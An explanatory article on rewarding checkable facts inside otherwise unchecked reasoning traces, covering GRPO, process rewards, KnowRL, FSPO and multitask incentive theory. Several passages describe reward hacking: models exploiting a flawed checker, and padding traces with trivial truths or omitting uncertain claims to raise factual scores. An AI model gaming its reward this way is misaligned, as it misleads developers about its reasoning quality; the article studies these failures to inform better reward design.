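# Rewarding checkable facts inside reasoning that is otherwise unchecked

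## Checked and unchecked statements in a chain of thought

Many large language models write out their working before they give an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. In a trace, a model may restate the question, recall facts, do arithmetic, or try an approach and abandon it, before reaching a conclusion near the end. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes between a query (the question, plus any documents that come with it), a trace and an answer. Developers often build the same division into the format. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) prompted its model to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another, so that a program could separate them.

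Anyone can look up some of the statements in a chain of thought, such as a date, a population figure, or the number a calculator returned. Others are inferences, such as the claim that one event caused another or that a rule covers the case at hand. Nobody can look these up, and judging one often takes as much thought as making it. Partial checking is a training scheme that verifies some of the statements, rewards the model when they pass, and leaves the rest unverified.

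An invented case makes this concrete. Someone asks a model why a firm's sales fell in 2023, and the trace reads:

> Sales fell 12% in 2023. A competitor opened in March 2023. The head office is in Leeds. So the competitor caused the fall.

A clerk with the firm's accounts and a business register could confirm the sales figure, the opening date and the address in a few minutes. The explanation doesn't depend on the address. No register lists causes, so a checker that works by lookup has to skip the claim about the cause.

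### How reinforcement learning scores a trace

In reinforcement learning for language models, developers sample responses from the model, give each a score, called the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the content of the trace. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and the process reward as a sum of scores over the intermediate steps.

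Training can improve a model's answers without anyone checking its reasoning, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to the format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

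The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the schemes for rewarding checked statements also use. For each question the model writes a group of *G* responses. Each gets a reward, $r_1$ to $r_G$, and the algorithm turns the reward of response *i* into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The advantage measures how far a response's reward is above or below the mean for the same question, in standard deviations. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Comparing responses within a group corrects for the question's difficulty. Bista points out that a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard theorem but poor on easy arithmetic, so it can only be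 judged against other attempts at the same problem.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73, and the other three have about −0.58 each. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

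In standard GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. If the sales trace is the one that ended in an accepted answer, the same +1.73 applies to the sales figure, the opening date, the remark about Leeds, and the leap from the competitor to the fall. Bista describes this as one final reward supervising many tokens, with nothing to show which ones contributed to it. With enough samples, the useless parts should average out because they appear about as often in failed responses as in successful ones, but a bad inference that tends to lead to the right answer does not.

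Reasoning traces often reach a correct final answer despite a faulty step. In ProcessBench, a benchmark cited by Lee and Hockenmaier, the rate of such traces reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Whether to count them as successes depends on what the designers wanted. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that if the aim is valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

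Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the problem in a setting where they could compute the right reasons exactly. They wrote sets of rules that allow or block a request to a computer system based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work through them all and list the reasons that determine each decision. This provides a true reward, an exact measure of what the designers want, which can be compared with any score that is easier to compute. The team then wrote explanations whose cited reasons ranged from faithful to irrelevant, and measured how often a checker of the decision alone would prefer the worse of two. The error rate was 0.504, about the same as choosing at random. Good and bad explanations mostly contain the same correct decision, so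 the checker gives them the same score, and each tie counts as half an error.

The same team trained a model on that outcome reward. The model soon gave the right decision every time, so the advantages fell to zero, and 137 of the 150 training steps carried no learning signal. Its reasons were still imperfect, but the reward could no longer improve them.

The obvious remedy is process rewards, which score each step of a trace. Developers usually train a separate model, called a process reward model, to do the scoring. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the method began with people reading solutions and marking every step right or wrong. Later projects generated the marks automatically, with formal proof tools or with a search for the first wrong step. Some process reward models output a score directly, and others write a critique first. All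 of these methods produce some wrong labels. *DeepSeekMath* reports that even PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, has errors in roughly 20% of its annotations.

GRPO also has a step-level version. In *DeepSeekMath*, a process reward model scores every step of every response in the group, and the algorithm normalises these scores together by their mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This version did better than the outcome version in the paper's mathematics experiments, but it still credits a sentence for the steps that follow it. Any later step that scored above average would raise the advantage of the remark about Leeds.

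DeepSeek nevertheless left process reward models out of the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1*. It gave reward hacking as its reason, meaning that the training score goes up while what the designers wanted gets worse or fails to improve. In one example the paper reports, DeepSeek trained a model against a learned judge of helpfulness, and the reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell.

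In a starker example from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the rate at which a flawed checker accepted a model's responses from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, although each sampled only 320 responses. Among the starting model's accepted responses, 56.2% already exploited the checker's flaw, so training had examples of the exploit to reinforce. This fits Gupta and Joshi's remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

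### What a checker can look up

These results leave a designer in an awkward spot. An outcome reward ignores the trace, and a model that judges every step of it, inferences included, is a target for hacking. Partial checking is an attempt at a middle way. It gives up on judging the inferences and rewards only those statements for which a fairly dependable check exists. Several sorts of statement qualify:

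- facts, which a checker compares with an encyclopaedia or some other knowledge base;
- sentences that are supposed to rest on a passage, which it compares with that passage;
- citation identifiers, where a program only has to confirm that "document 7" was among the documents the model received;
- tool outputs, where a program can run the search or calculation again and compare the result with the trace;
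- intermediate answers, such as a subtotal, or the name of the author in a question about where the author of some novel was born.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks of this kind wherever a task permits them, such as verifying the arithmetic in a solution or replaying a model's tool calls. It treats marking by rubric as weaker evidence to fall back on.

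How far to trust a pass depends on the checker, which may be a program that compares strings or numbers, a program that runs code, a database lookup, a trained classifier or another language model. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several of these, nearly all from checks on final answers. Programs that match answers tend to reject correct ones written in a different form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". On one set of mathematics problems, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same kind of problem accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Tests for computer code also tend to be too lenient. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from one software benchmark, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

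An ordinary program can reliably match a citation identifier. Schemes that reward facts usually use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, which is less reliable. The "checked" statements in a trace are therefore checked to very different standards.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adds together rewards for factual claims, formatting and the final answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the trace into separate factual claims and compares each with the most relevant entries in a knowledge base. The factual reward is the share of claims that the entries support, between 0 and 1. The formatting reward is 1 if the format is correct and −1 if it is not. The answer reward is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an explicit refusal to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. GRPO uses the total to compute a single advantage for the whole trace.

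Suppose the model writes four traces for the sales question, all in the right format and all ending in an answer that the evaluator accepts. If the shares of supported claims are 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the totals are 4, 4, 3.67 and 3.33, and the advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

The factual term can contribute at most 1 point out of 4, yet once the four answers tie it decides everything, because the formula divides by whatever spread is left. And if the trace about the competitor is one of the two with a perfect share, its advantage of +0.90 also reinforces "so the competitor caused the fall", which nobody checked. (The splitting model might extract that sentence as one more factual claim. An ordinary knowledge base would have no entry that settles it, so it would presumably count as unsupported, and the model would have a reason to state its conclusions less openly.)

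### Supported, needed, sufficient and used

Four properties of a statement matter in a trace like the one about the firm's sales, and a lookup tests for one of them.

| Property | What can have it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | a statement | Compare it with the source or record |
| Needed | a fact | Take it away and see whether the correct answer still follows from the rest |
| Jointly sufficient | a set of statements | Look for a possible case in which all of them hold and the conclusion is false |
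| Used | a statement or source | Alter it and see whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes |

The Leeds sentence is supported but unnecessary, because removing it makes the explanation neither stronger nor weaker. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) object to fact-checking rewards for this reason in *FaithRL*, since a model can earn them with chains of true statements that don't lead to the answer. Adding such statements to raise the score is called padding.

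An explanation can also need a fact that the knowledge base doesn't support. Blaming the competitor, for example, depends largely on whether the customers who left the firm went to the competitor. They may have, but if only private sales records show this, no public knowledge base will confirm it. A reward for supported statements then gives the model no credit for raising the point, and may even teach the model to leave it out.

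The sales figure and the opening date are both supported, and any argument that the competitor caused the drop needs both, but together they are not sufficient. Suppose the whole drop came in January and February, before the competitor opened. Both statements would still be true, but the conclusion would be false. One possible case like this is enough to show that the inference is invalid, even if the competitor really did cause the drop. Checking the premises more carefully would not help, because they are already correct.

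A model can just as easily produce statements that are sufficient for a conclusion but unsupported. For example, "sales were £50 million in 2022" and "sales were £44 million in 2023" entail a fall of 12%, even if the model made up both figures.

The last property, use, concerns the model and not the subject matter. The argument needs the competitor's opening date, but the model may not have used it. Suppose someone edits the trace so that the competitor opens in March 2025, then lets the model continue from there. If the model still blames the competitor for a fall in 2023, it was not using the date. It may have settled on the competitor before writing anything, and added the date because explanations usually have one. A model can likewise make a claim and then cite a source that played no part in it. It can also use a fact that the argument does not need. If changing "Leeds" to "Aberdeen"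 led the model to blame the oil price, it was using the city in this way.

Nwadike and colleagues propose testing what they call faithfulness in this way, by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. They distinguish faithfulness from validity because a model can rely on every step of a bad argument.

Papers define "needed" and "sufficient" differently, which matters when comparing their results. Arunkumar and colleagues define both by the rules of the task. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if no change to the remaining features could alter the decision, and it is a minimal sufficient reason if no feature can be dropped without making it insufficient. For example, if a rule blocks every guest, then "the user is a guest" is sufficient alone, whatever the other nine features are.

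Suppose the system blocks guests and also blocks flagged files, and a guest sends a flagged file. Either fact is enough to justify the block, so strictly speaking neither is needed. Under the framework, a cited reason therefore counts as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason.

Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions designed to have a single chain of evidence. A fact is then "needed" if it belongs to the smallest set of facts that answers the question. They also assume that a trace covering this set will reach the correct answer, which they call an idealisation and found to hold more than 80% of the time on standard benchmarks. People wrote the questions in those benchmarks so that a few documents together would provide the answer. The sales question is different, and for most questions about causes, no one can list all the facts needed to settle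 them.

A third approach defines the terms by the model's behaviour. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls a chain sufficient if putting it in place produces the correct answer, and a step necessary if the model no longer reaches the correct answer when that step is replaced with another and the later steps are free to adapt. This sense of "necessary" is closer to "used" than to "needed", because a model that had memorised the answer would have no necessary steps, even on a problem where a person starting from nothing would need every one.

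Lee and Hockenmaier sort the field's many evaluation criteria into four groups, two of which come close to properties in the table. Their "groundedness" is roughly support. Their "validity" means that a step follows from the steps before it, which is sufficiency applied one step at a time. They treat the criteria as independent and cite some evidence that judging them takes separate skills. On a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, how well an evaluator detected ungrounded steps was only weakly related to how well it detected invalid ones. One model, of a type trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below general language models on validity. This suggests that an evaluator that is good at checking facts will not necessarily be good at judging inferences. Because the result is about evaluators, it does not show that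 grounded traces are no more valid than others.

A reward for checked statements measures only one of the four properties, support. It doesn't measure whether a fact was needed, whether the facts together are enough to establish the conclusion, or whether the model would have answered differently without them. Training might still produce the other three properties if getting the facts right tends to go with reasoning well, or it might fill traces with supported statements without improving the reasoning.

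## The argument that checked facts improve the reasoning around them

Partial checking leaves the inferences alone, so anyone who expects it to improve them needs a reason. The bluntest version of the proposal is to reward the reasoning instead of the answer. Every output would have to show something checkable, such as a citation, a piece of code or an intermediate result. Where nothing of the kind exists, the model would give a probability and its grounds for it. The hope is that the checkable parts work as anchors and keep the rest of the trace close to the truth. Spelled out, this anchoring argument has four premises:

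1. False claims partway through a trace cause wrong conclusions.
2. True claims narrow down what can plausibly follow.
3. Credit for a fact also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.
4. Getting facts right and inferring well help each other, and do not compete for effort.

The claims about truth and falsehood apply to anyone's reasoning, while those about credit and effort are specific to training and much easier to doubt.

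### Do false steps cause wrong answers?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, looked for the source of a model's errors by reading its traces. They compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. On HaluEval-QA, where a model has to say which of two answers is factually correct, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. But they read only failures, so we can't tell from their count how often R1 made an equally bad step and still answered correctly.

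That requires looking at successful traces too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In solutions with the right final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, compared with about half the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer. Wrong steps and wrong answers are clearly correlated, though hard problems would tend to produce both even if neither caused the other.

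Computer code gives a cleaner test, because an interpreter can run the program and report every intermediate value. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) asks models to predict a program's output and the values of its variables at marked points. CodeReasoner-7B, which its developers trained on final outputs alone, got 85.6% of the outputs right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values. Some of those values may not have affected the output, but a model that worked out each output from the values it had just written down should still have failed more often. CodeReasoner-7B seems to have reached many outputs in some other way.

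A false step harms the answer when the model relies on it, but models often don't rely on the steps they write. Correcting a step the model doesn't rely on makes the trace more accurate without changing the answer.

### What a true statement rules out

A true statement rules out explanations only if it is relevant, and looking it up doesn't show whether it is. In the sales example, the competitor's opening date rules out some explanations, but the address in Leeds rules out none.

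True statements can also favor the wrong explanation. Suppose the firm's sales fell because its largest customer went bankrupt in 2023, and the trace omits the bankruptcy. "Sales fell 12%" and "a competitor opened in March" are both true, but together they make it seem more likely that the competitor caused the drop.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to measure narrowing. After each step, a program calculates how likely the model now is to give the correct answer. The step earns credit only if it raises that likelihood above the highest level reached by any earlier step. Suppose the likelihood starts at 20%, rises to 50% after the monthly sales figures, stays there after the remark about Leeds, and reaches 60% after a note on where the customers went. The sales figures earn 30 points of credit, the note on customers earns 10, and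 the remark about Leeds earns none. This method requires a known correct answer, so it couldn't be used for the sales question in practice. It also doesn't check whether a step is true, so a false step that happened to push the model towards the right answer would earn credit.

Better evidence that early correct statements guide later reasoning comes from *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Xie, Qiu and colleagues at Apple and Duke University. They trained models to alternate between private thinking and short public answers, so that a model states the result of one part of a question before going on to the next. They also trained a version that did all its thinking first and only then listed its intermediate answers. Across four benchmarks, rewarding correct intermediate answers raised the interleaved version's average accuracy from 34.6%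 to 44.9%, but raised the delayed version's only from 31.7% to 33.1%. The reward helped much more when there was still reasoning to come, which is what one would expect if true statements constrain what follows, though the model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Which sentences receive the credit

Standard GRPO gives a whole response one advantage, so credit for a fact reaches the reasoning that led to it, along with everything else in the trace. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports that 18.2% of the steps in successful solutions were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in failed solutions were right. A single reward based on each solution's answer would likewise reinforce those wrong steps and discourage the right ones.

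Li and Ng designed a scheme called Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, or FSPO, to separate the good sentences from the bad. It applies to questions that come with passages from Wikipedia as evidence. A classifier reads each sentence of the trace and gives it +1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. The reward for the whole response is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of the sentence scores. GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage $A$ for each response in the usual way, and FSPO then adjusts it for each sentence:

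$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the evidence entails the sentence} \\ -|A| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \\ A & \text{if it does neither} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the sales trace ends in a wrong answer and gets an advantage of −1.2. The three factual sentences match the records, so each gets +1.2. The records neither entail nor contradict "So the competitor caused the fall", so that sentence is neutral and keeps the −1.2. Training then makes the facts more likely and the bad inference less likely, which is a clear improvement on penalizing them all alike.

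Because the formula uses the size of $A$ and ignores its sign, a true sentence gets the strongest push in the responses furthest from the average, including the worst ones. In a fairly good response with an advantage of +0.5, the same three facts would get only +0.5 each. In both cases, the remark about Leeds gets the same push as the other facts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) ran into this problem with a related scheme, when its model began to write correct sentences that added no information.

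FSPO also weakens the link between facts and reasoning that the anchoring argument depends on. Each factual sentence gets its own credit, which no longer spreads directly to the reasoning that produced the fact. An inference that the evidence doesn't settle gets the whole response's advantage, which is based on the final answer and the average factual score. In a group where the answers differ, the answer usually matters more. A scheme that credits facts more precisely therefore has to leave more of the inferences to the outcome reward.

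Li and Ng have a separate argument for rewarding facts, which doesn't depend on credit spreading. When correct answers are rare, an outcome reward gives almost no guidance. If a model is right 2% of the time and answers each question eight times, all eight answers will be wrong for about 85% of the questions, and every advantage for those questions will be zero. If the eight traces differ in how many of their sentences the evidence supports, adding a factual term makes some advantages nonzero. Adjusting the signs can't do this alone, because the negative of zero is still zero. The factual term helps here, but, as with the four tied sales traces, the factual score then decides every advantage, whether or not it leads towards the answer.

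### Whether facts and inferences compete for effort

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a closely related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the test doesn't measure.

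In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance in basic skills. It can't measure thinking, so it pays nothing extra for it. The teacher does some of that work anyway, because the model allows for people who like part of their job. On each task the teacher stops at the point where a little more effort would cost more than it brings in. Working out how that point moves when the bonus rises gives

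$$\frac{dt_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{-C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}$$

The subscripts stand for second derivatives of the cost, and $C_{12}$ measures how much extra effort on basic skills raises the cost of a further bit of effort on thinking. The denominator is positive because the model assumes that effort gets steadily more costly. So paying for the measured task lowers effort on the unmeasured one exactly when $C_{12}$ is positive, as long as the teacher does some of both. This happens when both tasks draw on the same limited hours. If $C_{12}$ is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the bonus raises effort on both.

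The best bonus depends on the same term. The school should pay more for test scores than it otherwise would if the tasks help each other, and less if they compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the builder has to divide a single supply of effort between the two, and the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

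A good explanation needs both facts and inferences, but in this model that doesn't make them complements for the teacher. The need for both affects what the employer gets out of the work, while the teacher's choice depends only on pay and on how demanding the work is. Much of the appeal of the anchoring argument comes from confusing the two. True premises make a valid inference more valuable to the reader, but a model rewarded for the premises gets no extra reward for that value.

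Adding a reward for the final answer changes the result, because an accurate answer needs both correct facts and good inference. Let $a(t_1, t_2)$ be the accuracy of the answer and $w$ the reward for it. Repeating the calculation with this reward replaces the numerator $-C_{12}$ with $w a_{12} - C_{12}$, and the denominator is still positive at the model's best choice. Here $a_{12}$ measures how much more a good inference improves the answer when the facts are right. Rewarding facts now increases effort on inference if $w a_{12}$ is larger than $C_{12}$, the competition for effort. So the fourth premise could be true when a scheme rewards facts and answers together, even if it is false when the scheme rewards facts alone.

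A language model doesn't get tired, but the length of its responses and the amount of training are limited. These limits are the nearest equivalents to the limited hours an employee divides between tasks. Nobody can measure $C_{12}$ directly in a model, but experiments can show whether rewarding facts made the rest of its performance better or worse.

### KnowRL: fewer wrong answers, no more right ones

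KnowRL gives each trace a factual reward based on the share of its factual claims, or atomic facts, that are supported. A trace with no factual claims gets a factual reward of 0. KnowRL combines this reward with rewards for the format and the answer (+2 if correct, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong). Ren and colleagues took their training questions from three public datasets and used Wikipedia as the knowledge base, matching the people, places and things in each question to articles.

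The main result comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are very hard for small models. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67%, while refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. The remainder, which must be correct answers, was about 1.7% both before and after.

The test used 300 questions, so these percentages can be converted into numbers of answers. Wrong answers fell from 234 to 173, and refusals rose by the same amount, from 61 to 122. The number of correct answers stayed at five.

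Ren and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. For comparison, they used *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, regardless of what the trace contains. The table's figures for correct answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

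| Training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Wrong on SimpleQA | Refused | Correct, out of 300 | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00% | 20.33% | 5 | 40.91% |
| Format reward only | 74.00% | 24.00% | 6 | 39.39% |
| Format and facts | 80.67% | 17.33% | 6 | 47.47% |
| Format and answer | 60.67% | 37.33% | 6 | 38.89% |
| Format, answer and facts (KnowRL) | 57.67% | 40.67% | 5 | 36.87% |
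| KnowRL with −1 for refusing | 78.67% | 20.33% | 3 | 34.85% |
| TruthRL | 61.00% | 37.67% | 4 | 39.39% |

The reward for refusing explains most of this. When the team changed it from +1 to −1 and kept the factual term, wrong answers went back up to 78.67%. When they dropped the factual term and kept the reward for refusing, wrong answers still fell to 60.67%. TruthRL got almost the same result, differing from KnowRL by ten wrong answers in 300, which could easily be chance.

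The two schemes behave alike because both favor refusing a question unless the model is likely enough to be right. If $p is the model's chance of being right and the factual term is left aside, an attempt under KnowRL has an average reward of $2p - (1-p)$ and a refusal has a reward of 1, so attempting is better only when $p$ is above two thirds. Under TruthRL the threshold is one half. A model that gets 2% of the questions right should therefore refuse nearly all of them under either scheme. For someone using the model, a refusal is usually better than a confident mistake, but it isn't evidence that checking the facts in a trace improved the reasoning in it.

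The best support for the anchoring argument comes from the model rewarded for format and facts. It did worse on SimpleQA, where it refused less, but it scored 47.47% on GPQA against 39.39% for the format reward alone, a difference of about 16 questions out of 198. It also solved 40% of the AIME problems, against 30%. Neither GPQA nor AIME is a test of recalling encyclopaedia entries, so better facts may have gone along with better reasoning. But adding the answer reward lowered the GPQA score to 36.87%, below that of the untrained model. The extended Holmstrom and Milgrom calculation would predict the opposite if the model's effort worked like a teacher's.

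I would be unwise to build much on either number, a cautious reader might say, and the repeat runs bear this out.

When the team sampled five answers to each question and averaged the results, the untrained model's GPQA score rose from 40.91% to 45.45%, and KnowRL scored 46.97%. These repeat runs left out the version with format and facts. On a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than KnowRL in the single run (56.00% against 60.33%) but more in the repeat runs (49.07% against 40.20%).

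When a model has the information it needs, TruthRL can increase correct answers as well as teach refusal. In their own tests, Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B retrieved documents along with each question. On CRAG, the benchmark they trained on, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. They also tried adding a score for the quality of the reasoning, but report that the simple reward without it generally worked better.

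### FSPO: facts from Wikipedia and scores in mathematics

The results for FSPO are more encouraging. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems, using ordinary reinforcement learning for the mathematics. Accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%.

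Most of the improvement in mathematics presumably came from training on mathematics, so a fairer comparison is with plain GRPO trained on the same mixture of questions. FSPO scored higher than plain GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. It also beat a version that added the factual scores to the total reward but gave every sentence the same advantage. Only the Wikipedia questions came with evidence, so any benefit of fact-checking to mathematics had to carry over from them. The anchoring argument predicts this kind of result.

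There is also some evidence that factual training can compete with reasoning. Li and Ng varied the number of factual questions from 1,000 to 8,000. MATH-500 accuracy was similar up to 4,000 and lower at 8,000, and they suggest that the additional factual data may have hurt the mathematics. Scores on HaluEval-QA stopped improving after 2,000. Perhaps a small amount of factual training helps reasoning and a large amount hurts it, but one model and two benchmarks are thin support for a general rule.

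FSPO's traces also scored higher for factuality than those from plain GRPO, at about the same length, so the training did improve the factuality it rewarded. Li and Ng did not separately grade the neutral sentences, where most of the inferences would be, so the evidence that inference improved comes only indirectly, from the final answers.

*StepCodeReasoner* comes closer to a direct test, because its checker covers intermediate values that the output often depends on. Its model, trained with rewards for individual steps, got 80.7% of the intermediate values and 91.6% of the outputs right, compared with 63.5% and 85.6% for CodeReasoner-7B. The gain on outputs was only about a third as large as the gain on intermediate values. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the step rewards may not account for all of either gain.

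### Rewarding intermediate answers only when the final answer is right

Xie and colleagues compared rewarding every correct step with rewarding correct steps only in successful responses. They trained on two kinds of question with known intermediate answers. One was logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The other was questions that take several lookups, such as finding who wrote a book and then where that person was born.

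In their main scheme, the model receives the reward for intermediate answers only if the final answer is correct, the format is valid, and accuracy on the current batch of questions has not dropped by more than a small margin since the previous batch. A response with three correct intermediate answers and a wrong final answer therefore receives no reward for the intermediate answers.

The team compared several versions on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks:

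| Reward for correct intermediate answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| Always paid | 39.2% |
| Conditional, with partial credit for each correct step | 47.8% |
| Conditional, paid only if every step is correct | 48.9% |
| Conditional, with more for early correct steps | 50.1% |

Rewarding correct steps unconditionally made the model slightly worse than not rewarding them. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may have prioritized correct steps over a correct final result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers behave the same way when their tasks compete. The conditional reward removes this incentive because a correct step is rewarded only if the rest of the reasoning also succeeds.

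The gains were uneven. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 35.7% with no intermediate reward to 53.3% with the best conditional reward, and the advantage over ordinary training grew as the puzzles got harder. On the MATH benchmark, the best version reached 31.3%, slightly below the 32.3% of a model that did all its thinking before answering. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved less, from 70.4% to 74.3% on average. Xie and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the test for both their own method and the ordinary one, which probably inflates all of these figures. Because the conditional versions added three conditions at once, the comparison can't isolate the benefit of requiring a correct final answer.

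The intermediate answers in these datasets also differ from the facts that KnowRL and FSPO check, because the question writer chose them as steps toward the final answer. If a question asks where a book's author was born, the author's name is one such step, and a model can't earn the reward with a true remark about the book's publisher. KnowRL would count the same remark as a supported fact, though it would be irrelevant to the question even if the model's final answer were correct.

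## Raising the score by adding true statements

Suppose a trace makes four factual claims and the checker finds support for two of them. If the reward is the share of supported claims, as in KnowRL's factual term, the trace scores 2/4, or 0.5. Without learning anything, the model can raise the score to 8/10, or 0.8, by adding six trivial truths such as "Leeds is in England" and "2023 had twelve months", or to 2/2, or 1.0, by deleting the two unsupported claims.

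A reward based on the share of claims that are true is easy to exploit by padding the reasoning with true statements or by omitting claims. Designers often want the model to delete false claims. But if a false claim was a wrong guess about where a firm's customers went, deleting it leaves a gap in the argument that the reward doesn't penalize. A model can also drop true claims it is unsure of and keep only the safest ones.

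When the answers tie, the factual score alone determines the advantages, as it did with the sales traces. Suppose four responses have correct answers and factual scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, where the higher scores come from padding. The mean factual score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the padded responses get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Giving the factual term a hundredth of its weight would leave these advantages the same, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the differences from the mean.

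Padding still raises a response's advantage when some answers are wrong. If one of the unpadded answers is wrong, and a correct answer adds 1 point, the correct unpadded response gets an advantage of +0.19 and the padded ones get +0.75 each. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant called Dr. GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the tied example, its advantages would be ±0.15, and a smaller weight on the factual term would shrink them further, but the padded responses would still have higher advantages than the unpadded ones.

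### Share, count, recall and F1

Other scoring rules fail in other ways. Suppose the answer needs exactly three facts, and the original trace states two of them along with two false claims. *Share* is the fraction of claims that are supported, and *count* is the number of supported claims. *Recall* is the fraction of the needed facts that the trace states. *F1* combines recall, $R$, with precision, $P$, which here means the fraction of the trace's claims that the answer needs:

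$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Trace | Share | Count | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two needed facts and two false claims | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus six trivial truths | 0.80 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Two needed facts only | 1.00 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One needed fact only | 1.00 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All three needed facts only | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three needed facts, plus six trivial truths | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

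Share gives the last four traces the same score, although one of them omits two thirds of the facts the answer needs. Count rises with every additional true statement, and false claims don't change it. Recall rises only when a trace states a needed fact, but filler doesn't lower it, so a model that can't reliably tell which facts are needed scores best by stating everything it can.

Of the four, only F1 ranks the complete, unpadded trace above all the others, because its precision term measures the share of claims that were needed. If precision instead measured the share of claims that were supported, the padded trace in the second row would score 0.73 and the original 0.57, so padding would again raise the score. Measuring need requires someone to supply the list of needed facts.

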